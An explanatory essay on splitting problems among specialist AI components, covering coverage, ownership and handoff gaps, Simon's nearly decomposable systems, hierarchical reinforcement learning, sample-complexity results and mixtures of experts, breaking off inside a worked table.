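# Dividing problems among specialist AI systems, and the gaps left between them

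## What does it mean to divide a problem among specialist systems?

Engineers can train one AI model to handle a whole problem, or they can split the problem into tasks, give each task to a separate system and combine the results. Most software and most organisations have long divided work this way. Some people in AI also hope to reach general ability by combining many narrow systems. How far that can go depends on whether real problems can be divided into separate tasks, and on what happens to any part of the problem that no task covers.

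### A hospital with three AI systems

Hospitals already run divided AI, mostly without having planned it. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, describe the usual pattern. The radiology department buys a model that interprets images, the emergency department a score that ranks patients by risk, the operations office a scheduling program, and each tool runs on its own data feed under its own rules. (The three work for a technology company and want hospitals to adopt a single platform instead.)

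A hospital might use three AI systems, one to read scans, one to check prescriptions for dangerous doses and combinations, and one to book follow-up visits. A *task* here is a piece of work with a definite input and a standard for a good result. The scan reader, for example, takes a chest X-ray and should produce a correct list of findings. *Decomposition* means splitting a problem, here the care of a patient, into subtasks for separate systems, whose results the hospital then combines. Each system is a *component*, a term that covers trained models, ordinary programs and AI agents, which are language models that work through a job in steps and can use tools.

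Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) formalize this division in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*. Component $i$ turns an input $X_i$ into an output $Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$, where $\Theta_i$ is everything adjustable about the component, both its numerical weights and its written instructions. The input $X_i$ is whatever arrives from other components, joined together. A yes-or-no condition $c_{ji}$ opens or shuts the connection from component $j$ to component $i$, depending on the state of the case. In the hospital, the connection from the scan reader to the booking system opens when a scan report recommends another visit. If the designers wrote no condition for some kind of finding, the connection stays shut and the finding isn't passed on.

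A *specialist* is a component that someone built, trained or instructed for one narrow range of tasks, and a *generalist* is a single model meant for many kinds of task. The two differ in degree. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* (Jones, Buchlak and colleagues, 2021) calls an X-ray model narrow if it performs one or a few diagnostic tasks, and comprehensive if it does most of what a human expert would do with the same image. It places real models that cover 14, 72 and 124 findings along this spectrum. Even the model that covers 124 findings is a specialist within a hospital, since it cannot check a prescription.

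Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five levels. Level two is mastery of a closely related family of tasks, such as board games, and level five covers the full range of human cognitive tasks. According to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they were reacting to an earlier scheme that offered only "narrow" and "general".

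Regulators still need a cut-off for what counts as a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act gives a rough test, which is that the model used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations in training and can generate language, or images or video from text. Actual breadth can override the number, so a narrow model above it may not count and a broad model below it may. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of models too narrow to count.

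The system needs a *router*, the part that sends each case to the right component. In *TCAndon-Router* (2026), the router is a language model that receives the user's query and a plain-language description of every available agent, writes out its reasoning, and returns the set of agents to call. The medical router in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) chooses by the type of data and the type of decision, so a case with a heart trace and a question about cardiovascular risk goes to the heart-trace specialist. Both routers can choose only from the components on their lists.

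An *interface* is the agreed form in which one component passes its result to another. Hospitals use several, including the DICOM format, which packs a medical image together with the patient's details, and the HL7 and FHIR standards for exchanging records. Dhar and colleagues note that these standards have not removed local differences in what the data mean. An interface also determines how much information gets through. In *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (2025), an endoscopy agent converts what the images show into structured text for a central agent that weighs the whole case. The divided system did better than a single model, and the paper credits the text with filtering out noise. However, the central agent must rely on the endoscopy agent's choice of what to write down.

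The main alternative to dividing a problem among specialist systems is *end-to-end training*, in which developers train a whole system on the final result and let its inner parts take whatever form reduces the error. This is routine for a single neural network, because an algorithm called backpropagation can start from the error at the output and compute how every weight inside should change. Each step must be differentiable, which roughly means that a small change in a weight produces a small, calculable change in the result, so backpropagation cannot pass through a database lookup or a paragraph of text between two models. Lee and colleagues explain that developers of divided systems therefore use other methods, such as a second language model that criticises the output in words and suggests better instructions for each component. In our imaginary hospital, each vendor tunes its product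 on that product's own score, and no one trains anything on whether patients got the right treatment in time.

### Three ways for a division to fail

Suppose the scan reader looks only for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and moves those scans to the top of the radiologists' queue. Jones and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes comprehensive readers, point out that this moves other patients down the queue, including one whose scan shows free gas under the diaphragm, often the sign of a perforated bowel. That patient's scan is in a *coverage gap*, meaning that it falls outside every component's range of tasks. The tool could be perfectly accurate on pneumothorax and still cause this delay, so no test of the tool alone would reveal the problem.

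*Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* describes how a commercial AI took ten mock versions of a British radiology examination in 2022. It passed none under the normal marking rules. When the examiners left out the kinds of image it had not been trained on, such as abdominal X-rays, it passed two. The scores are out of date, but the difference between them shows how much a specialist system's result can depend on whether the test includes cases it was not trained for.

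An *ownership gap* is a duty that nobody assigned to any component. *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, a 2019 inquiry by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, centres on a case that involved no AI. A 76-year-old woman came to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors diagnosed a heart attack, put in a stent and sent her home. Twelve days after her chest X-ray, the radiology report identified a possible lung cancer. The report went to the emergency department, which had ordered the X-ray, but she had left days earlier. A letter and an email then went to the heart team, with a copy of the letter to her family doctor. The letters never arrived, and nobody acted on the email. Three months later, her family doctor found the report while looking into new symptoms. The woman died a little over two months after hospital doctors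 confirmed the cancer.

Radiology had reported the scan and cardiology had treated the heart, but guidance conflicted on who should have followed up. The General Medical Council and the British Medical Association held that the clinician who orders a test must act on the result, while the emergency doctors' college gave abnormal results to the team that admits the patient. HSIB found that in many hospitals nobody monitored whether a clinician had even acknowledged such a report, let alone acted on it. The three AI systems could easily leave the same gap. The scan reader reports a shadow on the lung and the booking system books the visits that someone requests, but neither is instructed to check that the shadow led to a visit.

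Small hospital studies suggest that the problem is common. In *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, 45 of 94 unexpected findings received no follow-up. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* covers only 25 patients with newly found cancers. Those most at risk of being lost to follow-up were new patients who went home without an appointment.

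*Handoff loss* is the drop in reliability when a component works from a summary of earlier work instead of the work itself. It is less conspicuous than a message that never arrives. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, built office tasks in which one AI agent, with the full record, correctly identified an unmet requirement, such as security approval before a document was sent out. A second step wrote a handoff note, and a third agent chose an action after seeing the note but not the full policy record. The third agent never took a forbidden action when the requirement was passed on unaltered. After several rounds of summary, the requirement was no longer stated as binding in 97.2% of cases, and 31.9% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

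Often the notes still mentioned a requirement but no longer presented it as a rule. One note mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. In the hospital, "do not dispense until the kidney test is back" might reach the next component as "kidney test pending". In a separate test, Sun and colleagues put the full requirement back into damaged notes, and the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero, so the third agent could obey the rule when the note stated it as one.

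The loss can be larger when the earlier work is unfinished. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared one agent that played eight rounds of a game with hidden rules to a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. Across six models, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from keeping its history, even though a person could state the rules of every game in 300 characters.

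### Who draws the lines

Discussions of divided AI often run together three arrangements that have little in common beyond the word "specialist".

In the imaginary hospital, people decided how to divide the work. They made reading scans one job and booking visits another, and they can print the list of jobs and look for what is missing.

Training can also produce the division, as in a mixture-of-experts network, where a learned router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks. Nobody assigns the sub-networks their jobs, and the jobs they end up with may not be ones a person could describe. *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning* (2026) observes that this routing usually works on the network's internal representations rather than through anything like a visible consultation. Some systems combine assigned roles with learned routing. The agents in *MedRoute*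 (2026) are recognisable medical specialists, but the router learns by trial and reward which to call as a diagnosis develops.

In the remaining arrangement, copies of one general model divide the work. The copies differ only in their instructions and usually run on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *MARC v1* (2026), an open-source clinical framework, separates its agents by instructions and not by model architecture. The first agent extracts two to four points of evidence and is instructed not to answer the question. The next receives the evidence and the original case, reasons through them and ends with a verdict. The last agent repeats the verdict. People chose how to divide the work, so the framework also belongs in the same category as the hospital.

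When the specialists are copies of one general model, coverage gaps are less of a worry because each agent can usually attempt a case outside its assigned role. Ownership gaps and handoff losses remain, and errors may also coincide. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) counts shared origins as an advantage, since copies of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. However, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) notes that parallel answers from the same base model tend to go wrong together, so a second opinion from a copy is less useful than one from an independent source.

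### What people disagree about

The oldest dispute is whether real problems split cleanly enough, and both sides now have theorems. Anchan and Sen trace much of the conflict to different assumptions. Results in favour of a single agent assume that it uses a long record as effectively as a short one, in which case a summary can only lose information. Results in favour of splitting often let the divided system make many more calls to the model. Anchan and Sen argue that splitting helps when the errors that a fresh, short context avoids outweigh the errors that the handoff adds, so the answer depends on the task and its length.

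A second claim is that the gaps are serious and hard to see. A sceptic could reply that a known gap is an engineering problem, because the hospital can buy another component, assign the missing duty or pass on the full record. Much then depends on whether anyone notices the gap. Sun and colleagues found that telling the last agent to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes it received were still defective. An inspector who looked only at the final actions would have found almost nothing wrong. The effort needed to fill the gaps also matters. *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists*, a 2024 article, argues that so many of a radiologist's tasks remain uncovered that building a model for each would be exhausting.

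The third claim is that coarse divisions, with a few broad tasks instead of many small ones, turn into general systems. "Read every kind of scan and recommend what to do" counts as one task, but a component would need to know a good deal of general medicine to do it well. A system can also become general as a whole while every component stays limited. Tomašev and colleagues call this a patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do). In his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler welcomed something similar, a growing collection of AI services that together cover nearly every task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later forum post, objects that he left out foundation models.

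This matters for safety because people often propose narrow systems on the grounds that they are easier to bound and check. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and only the whole, under strict human control, is both general and highly capable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that interacting agents may cause harm that no one could have predicted from the properties of each agent. Certifying every component would offer little protection against that kind of harm.

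## Which problems come apart cleanly, and how can one tell?

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) is still the usual starting point for this question. Simon noticed that companies, cells, books and economies all consist of parts within parts. He suggested that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so anyone who studies one part can ignore nearly all of the rest.

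### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon's main example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions split each room into cubicles. The smallest version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. A1 shares a wall with B1, and A2 with B2. Each entry below gives the degrees per hour that one cubicle gains for every degree by which the other is warmer. The numbers are made up.

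$$
\begin{array}{c|cc|cc}
 & A_1 & A_2 & B_1 & B_2\\ \hline
A_1 & - & 1 & 0.02 & 0\\
A_2 & 1 & - & 0 & 0.02\\ \hline
B_1 & 0.02 & 0 & - & 1\\
B_2 & 0 & 0.02 & 1 & -
\end{array}
$$

The large numbers fall into two blocks, one for each room, and the other numbers are small or zero. Simon calls a system with this pattern *nearly decomposable* because interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them.

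Suppose the cubicles start at 30, 10, 14 and 6 degrees. After three hours the two cubicles in room A are within a twentieth of a degree of each other, while the rooms are still almost nine degrees apart. After four days the rooms differ by a fifth of a degree, and the whole building is close to 15 degrees. Simon concludes that each part of a system like this behaves almost as if the others were absent in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through some summary of their state. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the building over several days.

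A problem is easiest to divide well when each component can work alone for a while and needs only a short message from the others. Handoff loss should then be small.

However, weak links can still decide the outcome. Room A would have settled at 20 degrees by itself, but it ended up near 15 because of a wall that hardly mattered in the first three hours. Watson and Pollack argue in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems* that people who borrow Simon's idea often forget this. They point out that a diagram with few connections between modules is some guide to immediate effects but a much weaker guide to later ones, because one module may be very sensitive to small changes in another. For example, a car engine is complicated inside and connects fairly simply to the rest of the car, but the car still needs that connection to be right.

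Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but claims that they are common in nature. The price of most goods, for instance, depends mainly on the prices of a few other goods and some broad averages. He makes an exception for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most of the economy. He also admits that complex systems without this structure might escape our notice, because we could neither remember nor calculate enough to understand them. If that is right, even a long list of nearly decomposable examples is weak evidence of how common such problems are in general.

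### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for building things from parts concerns two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both make watches with 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer it, the watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten larger pieces into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the piece he is working on. He has to complete 111 pieces per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself).

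If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He gets there by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes, which counts against Hora by a factor of 111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and costs Hora about 5, a factor of 20.
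- Tempus finishes only 44 attempts in a million and Hora finishes nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

The product is $20 \times 20{,}000 / 111 \approx 3{,}600$, which Simon rounds up.

The exact figure is about half of his. Let $E_n$ be the expected number of parts a watchmaker adds before he manages $n$ in a row without an interruption, and let $p$ be the chance of an interruption. He first has to manage $n-1$ in a row and then add one more, and with probability $p$ that last step fails and he is back at the beginning. So $E_n = E_{n-1} + 1 + pE_n$, which works out to

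$$E_n = \frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per watch. Hora adds about 10.6 for each of his 111 assemblies, or roughly 1,170 per watch, so Tempus adds about 2,000 times as many.

The discrepancy comes from the factor of 20. Hora loses roughly five parts when the phone interrupts him, but Simon then multiplies by the number of attempts, including the nine in ten that succeed and use all ten parts. Hora's average attempt uses about 9.6 parts, so the factor should be about 10.5. Simon's argument still holds by a wide margin with this smaller factor.

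The rate of interruptions matters much more. At one interruption per thousand parts, the same formula makes Hora only about 1.5 times as fast as Tempus. If the phone never rang, Hora would be slower, because he makes 1,110 joins and Tempus makes 1,000. Dividing the work adds a fixed amount of extra work, so it saves time only if long undivided jobs keep going wrong.

The parable also assumes that stable subassemblies exist. If Hora's ten-part pieces fell apart as soon as he put them down, he would be no better off than Tempus. When Simon applies the parable to evolution, he says that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on which stable intermediate forms are available, but he never shows that a given problem has stable subassemblies.

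Watson and Pollack add that neither watchmaker has to search, since both already know how the parts fit together. Most problems people want AI to solve do involve a search. Simon's example of such a problem is opening a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough.

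A click shows that one part of the answer is right, whatever the other parts are. Few real problems give such a signal. Watson and Pollack note that the clicking dials are completely independent, so organising them further doesn't help. A safe with 100 clicking dials takes about 5,000 attempts whether or not a louder click marks each completed group of ten. Harder and more typical problems fall between a safe with clicking dials and one with silent dials. Work on one part narrows the options, but the best option depends on the rest of the problem.

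### How perfect parts can make an imperfect whole

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses the example of a robot in a room with two doors to show that a system can fall short even when no component makes a mistake. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from trial and reward which action to take in each situation, and the resulting rule is its *policy*. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer splits the job into subtasks, defines when each one is finished, and assigns local rewards to the different ways of finishing if some are better than others.

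Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most total reward of any policy that the programmer's division of the problem allows. He calls it *recursively optimal* if each subtask is done as well as possible by its own standard, given how the subtasks below it behave. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality.

Suppose a robot must leave a room and reach a goal outside in as few steps as possible. Door A is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal. Door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. The programmer creates one specialist for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal from outside, and treats both doors as equally good exits. The first specialist goes through door A because it is closer. The second then takes the shortest path to the goal. The trip takes 15 steps, but going through door B would have taken 9.

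Neither specialist made an error. The first took the quickest way out of the room, and the second took the quickest way from door A to the goal, so tests of either component would find nothing to fix. The fault lies in the instruction to leave the room, which left out how far each door is from the goal.

The programmer can fix this by assigning a value to each exit. If door A is worth −12 and door B −4, the totals become −15 and −9, and the specialist chooses door B. The values needn't be accurate, as long as door B's is more than two points higher than door A's, so in this case the specialist needs very little information about the world outside.

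The repair makes the specialist harder to reuse. If the goal moves to a spot 4 steps from door A and 12 from door B, the repaired specialist still heads for door B and the trip takes 17 steps, while the original would have taken 7. The programmer could give the specialist the goal's location, but then it has to learn what to do for every possible location, and it can no longer ignore the rest of the building. Dietterich describes this as a direct tradeoff. A subtask defined without regard to its context is easy to learn and can be reused anywhere, with results that will be "more or less optimal", while one that always fits its context generally has to keep track of the whole problem.

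He prefers to start with the reusable version and relax it where necessary. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) similarly notes that a designer using MAXQ can pass extra facts to particular subtasks and leave the others alone. A program can also find the exit values itself. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the whole problem, takes better values from the solution and repeats. It reaches the hierarchical optimum, but it has to solve the problem many times and may save no time over leaving it undivided.

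Badly chosen subtasks can keep a system from ever reaching its goal, not just waste a few steps. In one version of the two-room problem, Dietterich lets the robot walk back through the doors and counts the second room's subtask as complete if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. This definition is natural because it closely resembles the one for the first room. But from most starting points, the robot now walks back and forth between the rooms forever, even though both specialists complete their subtasks every time.

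On one navigation problem, MAXQ learned roughly three times as fast as an undivided learner when each subtask could ignore facts irrelevant to it. When subtasks could not ignore those facts, MAXQ learned much more slowly than the undivided learner. The undivided learner's final routes were also shorter, by about one step on average. Faster learning is often worth a slightly worse final result, particularly when training is expensive, but the designer should know about the trade-off.

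Finer divisions can make the problem of local rewards worse. *StructRL* (2026) trained robots on long tasks and rewarded them for completing subtasks. With an average of 14 subtasks per task, the robots succeeded 44.1% of the time, 6.3 percentage points below the rate at the best level of division. The total reward for subtasks had grown with the number of subtasks. Capping that total and changing nothing else raised the success rate to 47.7%, so the size of the total accounted for more than half of the loss.

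### When the pieces need less data

The robot's components fell short because of the objectives they were given. Dividing a problem can also greatly reduce the amount of data a system needs to learn.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network with only 11,856 adjustable weights to find the last digit of $a \cdot b + c \cdot d$, where each letter is a digit from 0 to 9. He compared a single network trained on complete problems with a pipeline in which a multiplication specialist finds the last digits of the two products and an addition specialist combines them. Both approaches had 160 training examples. Ootani repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and counted a run as a success if accuracy on unseen problems reached 70%. He also tried two strengths of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and, up to a point, helped these networks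 learn the general rule.

| System | Training examples | Mean accuracy, weak decay | Mean accuracy, stronger decay | Successful runs, weak / stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 160 whole problems | 20% | 21% | 0 / 0 of 10 |
| One network that writes out the intermediate digits | the same 160 problems | 27% | 31% | 0 / 0 of 10 |
| Pipeline of two specialists | 80 products and 80 sums | 70% | 89% | 4 / 10 of 10 |

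There are 10,000 possible problems, so 160 examples cover 1.6% of them. The single-digit multiplication and addition tables have only 100 entries each, so 80 examples cover 80% of each table. Ootani concludes that this difference in coverage explains the result. The pipeline's specialists were trained with the correct intermediate digits, but that alone doesn't explain its success, because the network in the middle row of the table was trained with them too and still failed.

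With 3,000 examples, the single network succeeded at the task in all ten runs. Dividing the problem reduced the number of examples needed here but wasn't necessary to solve it.

It also matters that this problem splits exactly. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, so the multiplication specialist needs to pass on only the last digit of each product. For $7 \cdot 8 + 6 \cdot 9$, the products are 56 and 54, so it passes on 6 and 4. The addition specialist adds these and keeps the last digit, 0, which is also the last digit of the full sum, 110. The same components passing the same digits can't reliably find the tens digit of the sum, because 6 and 4 could have come from $6 + 4 = 10$ or from $16 + 4 = 20$, which have different tens digits.

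Ootani found that the addition specialist often memorised its training examples without learning to add, a weakness that isn't visible in the average accuracy. In one run, the pipeline was right 97% of the time when the two intermediate digits were a pair from the adder's training set, and 10% when they weren't, which is what guessing would give. The multiplication specialist must have been working well for the first figure to be so high. In two runs, the adder learned the general rule and this difference in accuracy disappeared.

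The adder has a small coverage gap, though anyone reading its description, "adds two digits," would assume that it adds any two digits. The pipeline scored well overall because most test problems happened to produce familiar pairs. A change upstream that produced different pairs could lower the score sharply, even if the adder stayed the same.

Ootani's network is tiny and its task is a toy problem, so the percentages won't carry over to large models. But the arithmetic of coverage should carry over wherever the possible combinations of inputs multiply and each part of the problem depends on only a few inputs. A person had also already worked out how to split the problem, which was easy in this case.

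### When one piece depends on another

In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, Su and Wu (2026) worked out how the number of training examples should change when several language-model agents share a task. They cut an answer into $K$ consecutive segments and assign each to its own agent. Subtasks are independent if the reward for each segment depends only on the original question and that segment, and dependent if it also depends on earlier segments.

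Let $d$ be the number of effective adjustable parameters in a single agent that does everything, $d_i$ the number in specialist $i$, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable shortfall from the best possible reward. Leaving out logarithmic terms, Su and Wu show that the following numbers of examples are enough:

$$N_{\text{single}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{independent}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{dependent}} \sim \frac{K^2 \sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

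Four specialists, each a quarter the size of a single agent, need about a quarter as many examples as that agent if their subtasks are independent, because every example teaches all four at once and the hardest subtask determines how many are needed. If the subtasks are dependent, the specialists need sixteen times as many examples as the single agent. This factor of $K^2$ reflects a worst case in which each agent's errors disrupt the agents after it. On these figures, division with dependent subtasks reduces the number of examples needed only if the four specialists together have less than a sixteenth of the single agent's parameters.

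These formulas are upper limits on what is needed, and a higher upper limit doesn't prove that a system will need more, so the experiments are important. Su and Wu first used small networks on an artificial problem in which they could make each output depend on the average of the earlier ones. Then they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They created independent subtasks by joining several unrelated questions, and dependent subtasks by splitting one solution into a thinking stage and a solving stage. In both settings the specialists learned from fewer examples when subtasks were independent, and the single agent did better when they were dependent. The difference grew with the number of agents.

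Designers could also treat dependent subtasks as independent and accept some error. Su and Wu let $\alpha$ stand for the largest possible difference between the true reward and the reward that the simplified division uses. The number of examples needed is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon - 2\alpha)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the specialists need about six times as many examples as they would with a perfect division. If $\alpha$ reaches 0.05, the guarantee no longer holds, however much data there is.

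I think a dependence between two parts does much less harm when the intermediate result has a right answer of its own. In Ootani's pipeline, the adder depends on the multiplier, but each product has a correct last digit, so Ootani could train the adder on true digits without exposing it to the multiplier's mistakes. The later addition also doesn't change what the multiplier should output. No one can write down the correct "thinking" for a mathematics question in the same way, because its value depends on whether it helps with the solution.

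Whether dividing a problem helps also depends on its size. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) tested a language model on replacing each word in a list with its number of letters and then reversing the list. Splitting the task into linked subtasks did worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on small problems and better on larger ones, with the crossover at a problem size between five and seven. Like Hora's method, division adds a fixed amount of extra work, which is worthwhile only when the job is long enough.

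### Giving the exact parts to ordinary software

If an intermediate result has a right answer, a designer might not need a trained model to find it. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tests this idea in a program for editing 3D scenes. A user types a request in ordinary English, and the system has to work out which objects the user means, which operation to apply and what values to use. It also has to split requests that contain several edits and sometimes name an unlabeled shape.

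Gowda ran nine language models on 88 test cases. The models ranged from one with about half a billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, to large Claude models. In the original arrangement, the model composed the whole edit. In the decomposed arrangement, ordinary software looked up the object and chose the operation when the request was clear, and split combined requests when the split was clear. The model supplied the values and the names of shapes, and made the ambiguous choices. The results below are for the smallest model and for Claude Fable 5.1, the best performer overall.

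| Subtask | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding the object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Extracting the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Splitting combined requests | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming an unlabelled shape | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

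After decomposition, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of the nine scored 91% on finding the object. Scores for the values and for combined requests still varied a little but no longer rose much with model size. The larger models were still better at naming shapes. The smallest model had previously failed mostly because it couldn't produce a readable command. It no longer had this problem, and its average response time fell from about 3 seconds to 0.3.

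Some of this is true by definition. If ordinary software chooses the operation, the choice of model can't affect which one is chosen, as Gowda himself says. For him, the open question is how much of a system's reliability can move into the software, and with what drawbacks.

The table is less favorable to the decomposed system than his summary suggests. Six of the nine models had scored 95% or more on choosing the operation, and all six dropped to 86% in the decomposed system. The scores became equal partly because the strong models got worse. The software got three of the 22 test cases wrong, and a better model can't correct them. The decomposed system is clearly better for someone who wants to run a small model on a laptop, but it raised Fable 5.1's overall score by only one point.

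Naming shapes was the task that refused to decompose, and Gowda's explanation is convincing. The software can find "the lamp" only because a person has already labelled an object as a lamp. Working out what an unlabelled shape is means producing the labels on which everything else in the system relies. (There were only nine shapes to name, so the gap between 67% and 100% is three shapes. The direction is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain.)

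Gowda gives three conditions that a domain must meet before ordinary software can take over in this way. Every object must have a stable name assigned by a person, the system must be able to list every object present, and every operation must either work completely or fail completely. File systems and databases meet these conditions, but a photograph meets none of them because it has no names, no list of contents and no operations that either work or fail completely. Gowda measured only one domain, and his other examples are illustrations from his own projects.

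### Some tests of separability

No single test will settle whether a problem comes apart, but several are cheap enough to try before building anything.

One way to test a division is to look for two cases that produce the same message but need different responses. The tens-digit problem fails this test because "6 and 4" fits both 10 and 20. In the imaginary hospital, the scan reader might send the booking system "small lung nodule, follow-up advised" for two patients. If one patient's nodule has doubled in size since last year, the two need very different appointments. One such pair proves that the interface is too narrow. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the interface is wide enough, especially if the search was short.

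One way to test whether a component can be handled separately is to change its surroundings and see whether its best output changes. If the robot's room stays the same but moving the goal changes the best door, the specialist for leaving the room needs some information about the goal, and the next step is to find out how little is enough. This should be measured on the final result, because the wall between Simon's two rooms looked unimportant for the first few hours.

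**Designers can solve a few small cases whole.** An undivided solution may be impractical for everyday use but still feasible for twenty examples. Comparing it with the divided system shows how much performance is lost by dividing the problem. In the two-door room, the undivided solution takes 9 steps and the divided system takes 15. A designer can then decide whether faster learning and reusable parts justify the extra steps. Without the comparison, a system built from excellent components could keep taking 15 steps because nobody knew that fewer were possible.

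One way to tell whether a problem divides cleanly is to ask if someone could mark the intermediate result without seeing the final one. The last digit of a product can be marked on its own, but the second paragraph of an essay can only be judged with the paragraphs around it. Where nobody can mark the intermediate result, Su and Wu's figures for dependent subtasks are the safer guide, and it is probably better to train those steps together or leave them to one component.

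One test is to give each component inputs that its neighbouring components could produce but that were missing from its training data. Ootani used this test to find that the adder could not add. It requires a list of everything the neighbours could produce, which is easy to make for pairs of digits and hard for paragraphs of text.

Gowda's three conditions help with the narrower decision of whether a step needs a trained model at all. Checking a prescription against a table of dangerous combinations probably meets them, if every drug has a code and the record lists everything the patient takes. Reading the scan does not meet them, and neither does noticing that the patient also takes something unrecorded from a health-food shop.

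## Can a learning system find its own division of labour?

In most of the examples so far, such as Ootani's digit pipeline and Dietterich's two-door room, a person had worked out where to divide the problem. For many problems nobody knows a good division in advance, so it would help if training could find one. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) showed a way to do this, and many large language models now use a version of it.

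### How a small lead becomes a speciality

If a single network learns several subtasks, a change that improves it on one can make it worse on another. Jacobs and colleagues used a *mixture of experts* instead, a set of small networks that all receive the same input and each give a complete answer. The router, which they call a gating network, usually sees the input too. It gives expert $i$ a score $x_i$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

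$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Earlier systems blended the experts' answers in these proportions and trained on the error of the blend. Suppose the correct answer is 2, and two experts with weights of 75% and 25% answer 4 and −4. The blend is 2, so the error is zero, although neither expert is close to the correct answer. Training on the blend makes each expert cancel out the others' mistakes. Hinton, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, points out in his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts* that this can push an expert away from the correct answer.

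The 1991 method compares each expert with the correct answer separately. If $d$ is the correct answer and $o_i$ is expert $i$'s answer, the loss on one training case is

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}(d-o_i)^2}.$$

The loss is low if some expert with a large weight is close to the correct answer, however wrong the others are. Expert $i$'s share of the credit, $r_i$, is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Training moves the expert's answer in proportion to $r_i(d-o_i)$ and its score in proportion to $r_i-p_i$. An expert with little credit for a case therefore learns little from it.

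Take two cases with correct answers of +2 and −2, and two experts so simple that each gives the same answer to both. Expert A starts at +0.1 and expert B at −0.1. The gate can tell the cases apart but starts with equal weights. To keep the arithmetic short, let training adjust the answers and scores directly, by half of the amounts above. (In a real network it adjusts the weights that produce them.)

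On the +2 case, A is off by 1.9 and B by 2.1. The exponential terms are 0.164 and 0.110, so A gets 60% of the credit. On the −2 case, A gets 40%. The first case pulls A up by $0.60 \times 1.9 = 1.14$, and the second pulls it down by $0.40 \times 2.1 = 0.84$. A moves by half the difference, from 0.10 to 0.25. The gate's weight on A for the +2 case rises from 50% to 52%. The same thing happens to B in the other direction.

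| Updates so far | A's answer | Gate's weight on A, +2 case | A's share of the credit, +2 case |
|---|---|---|---|
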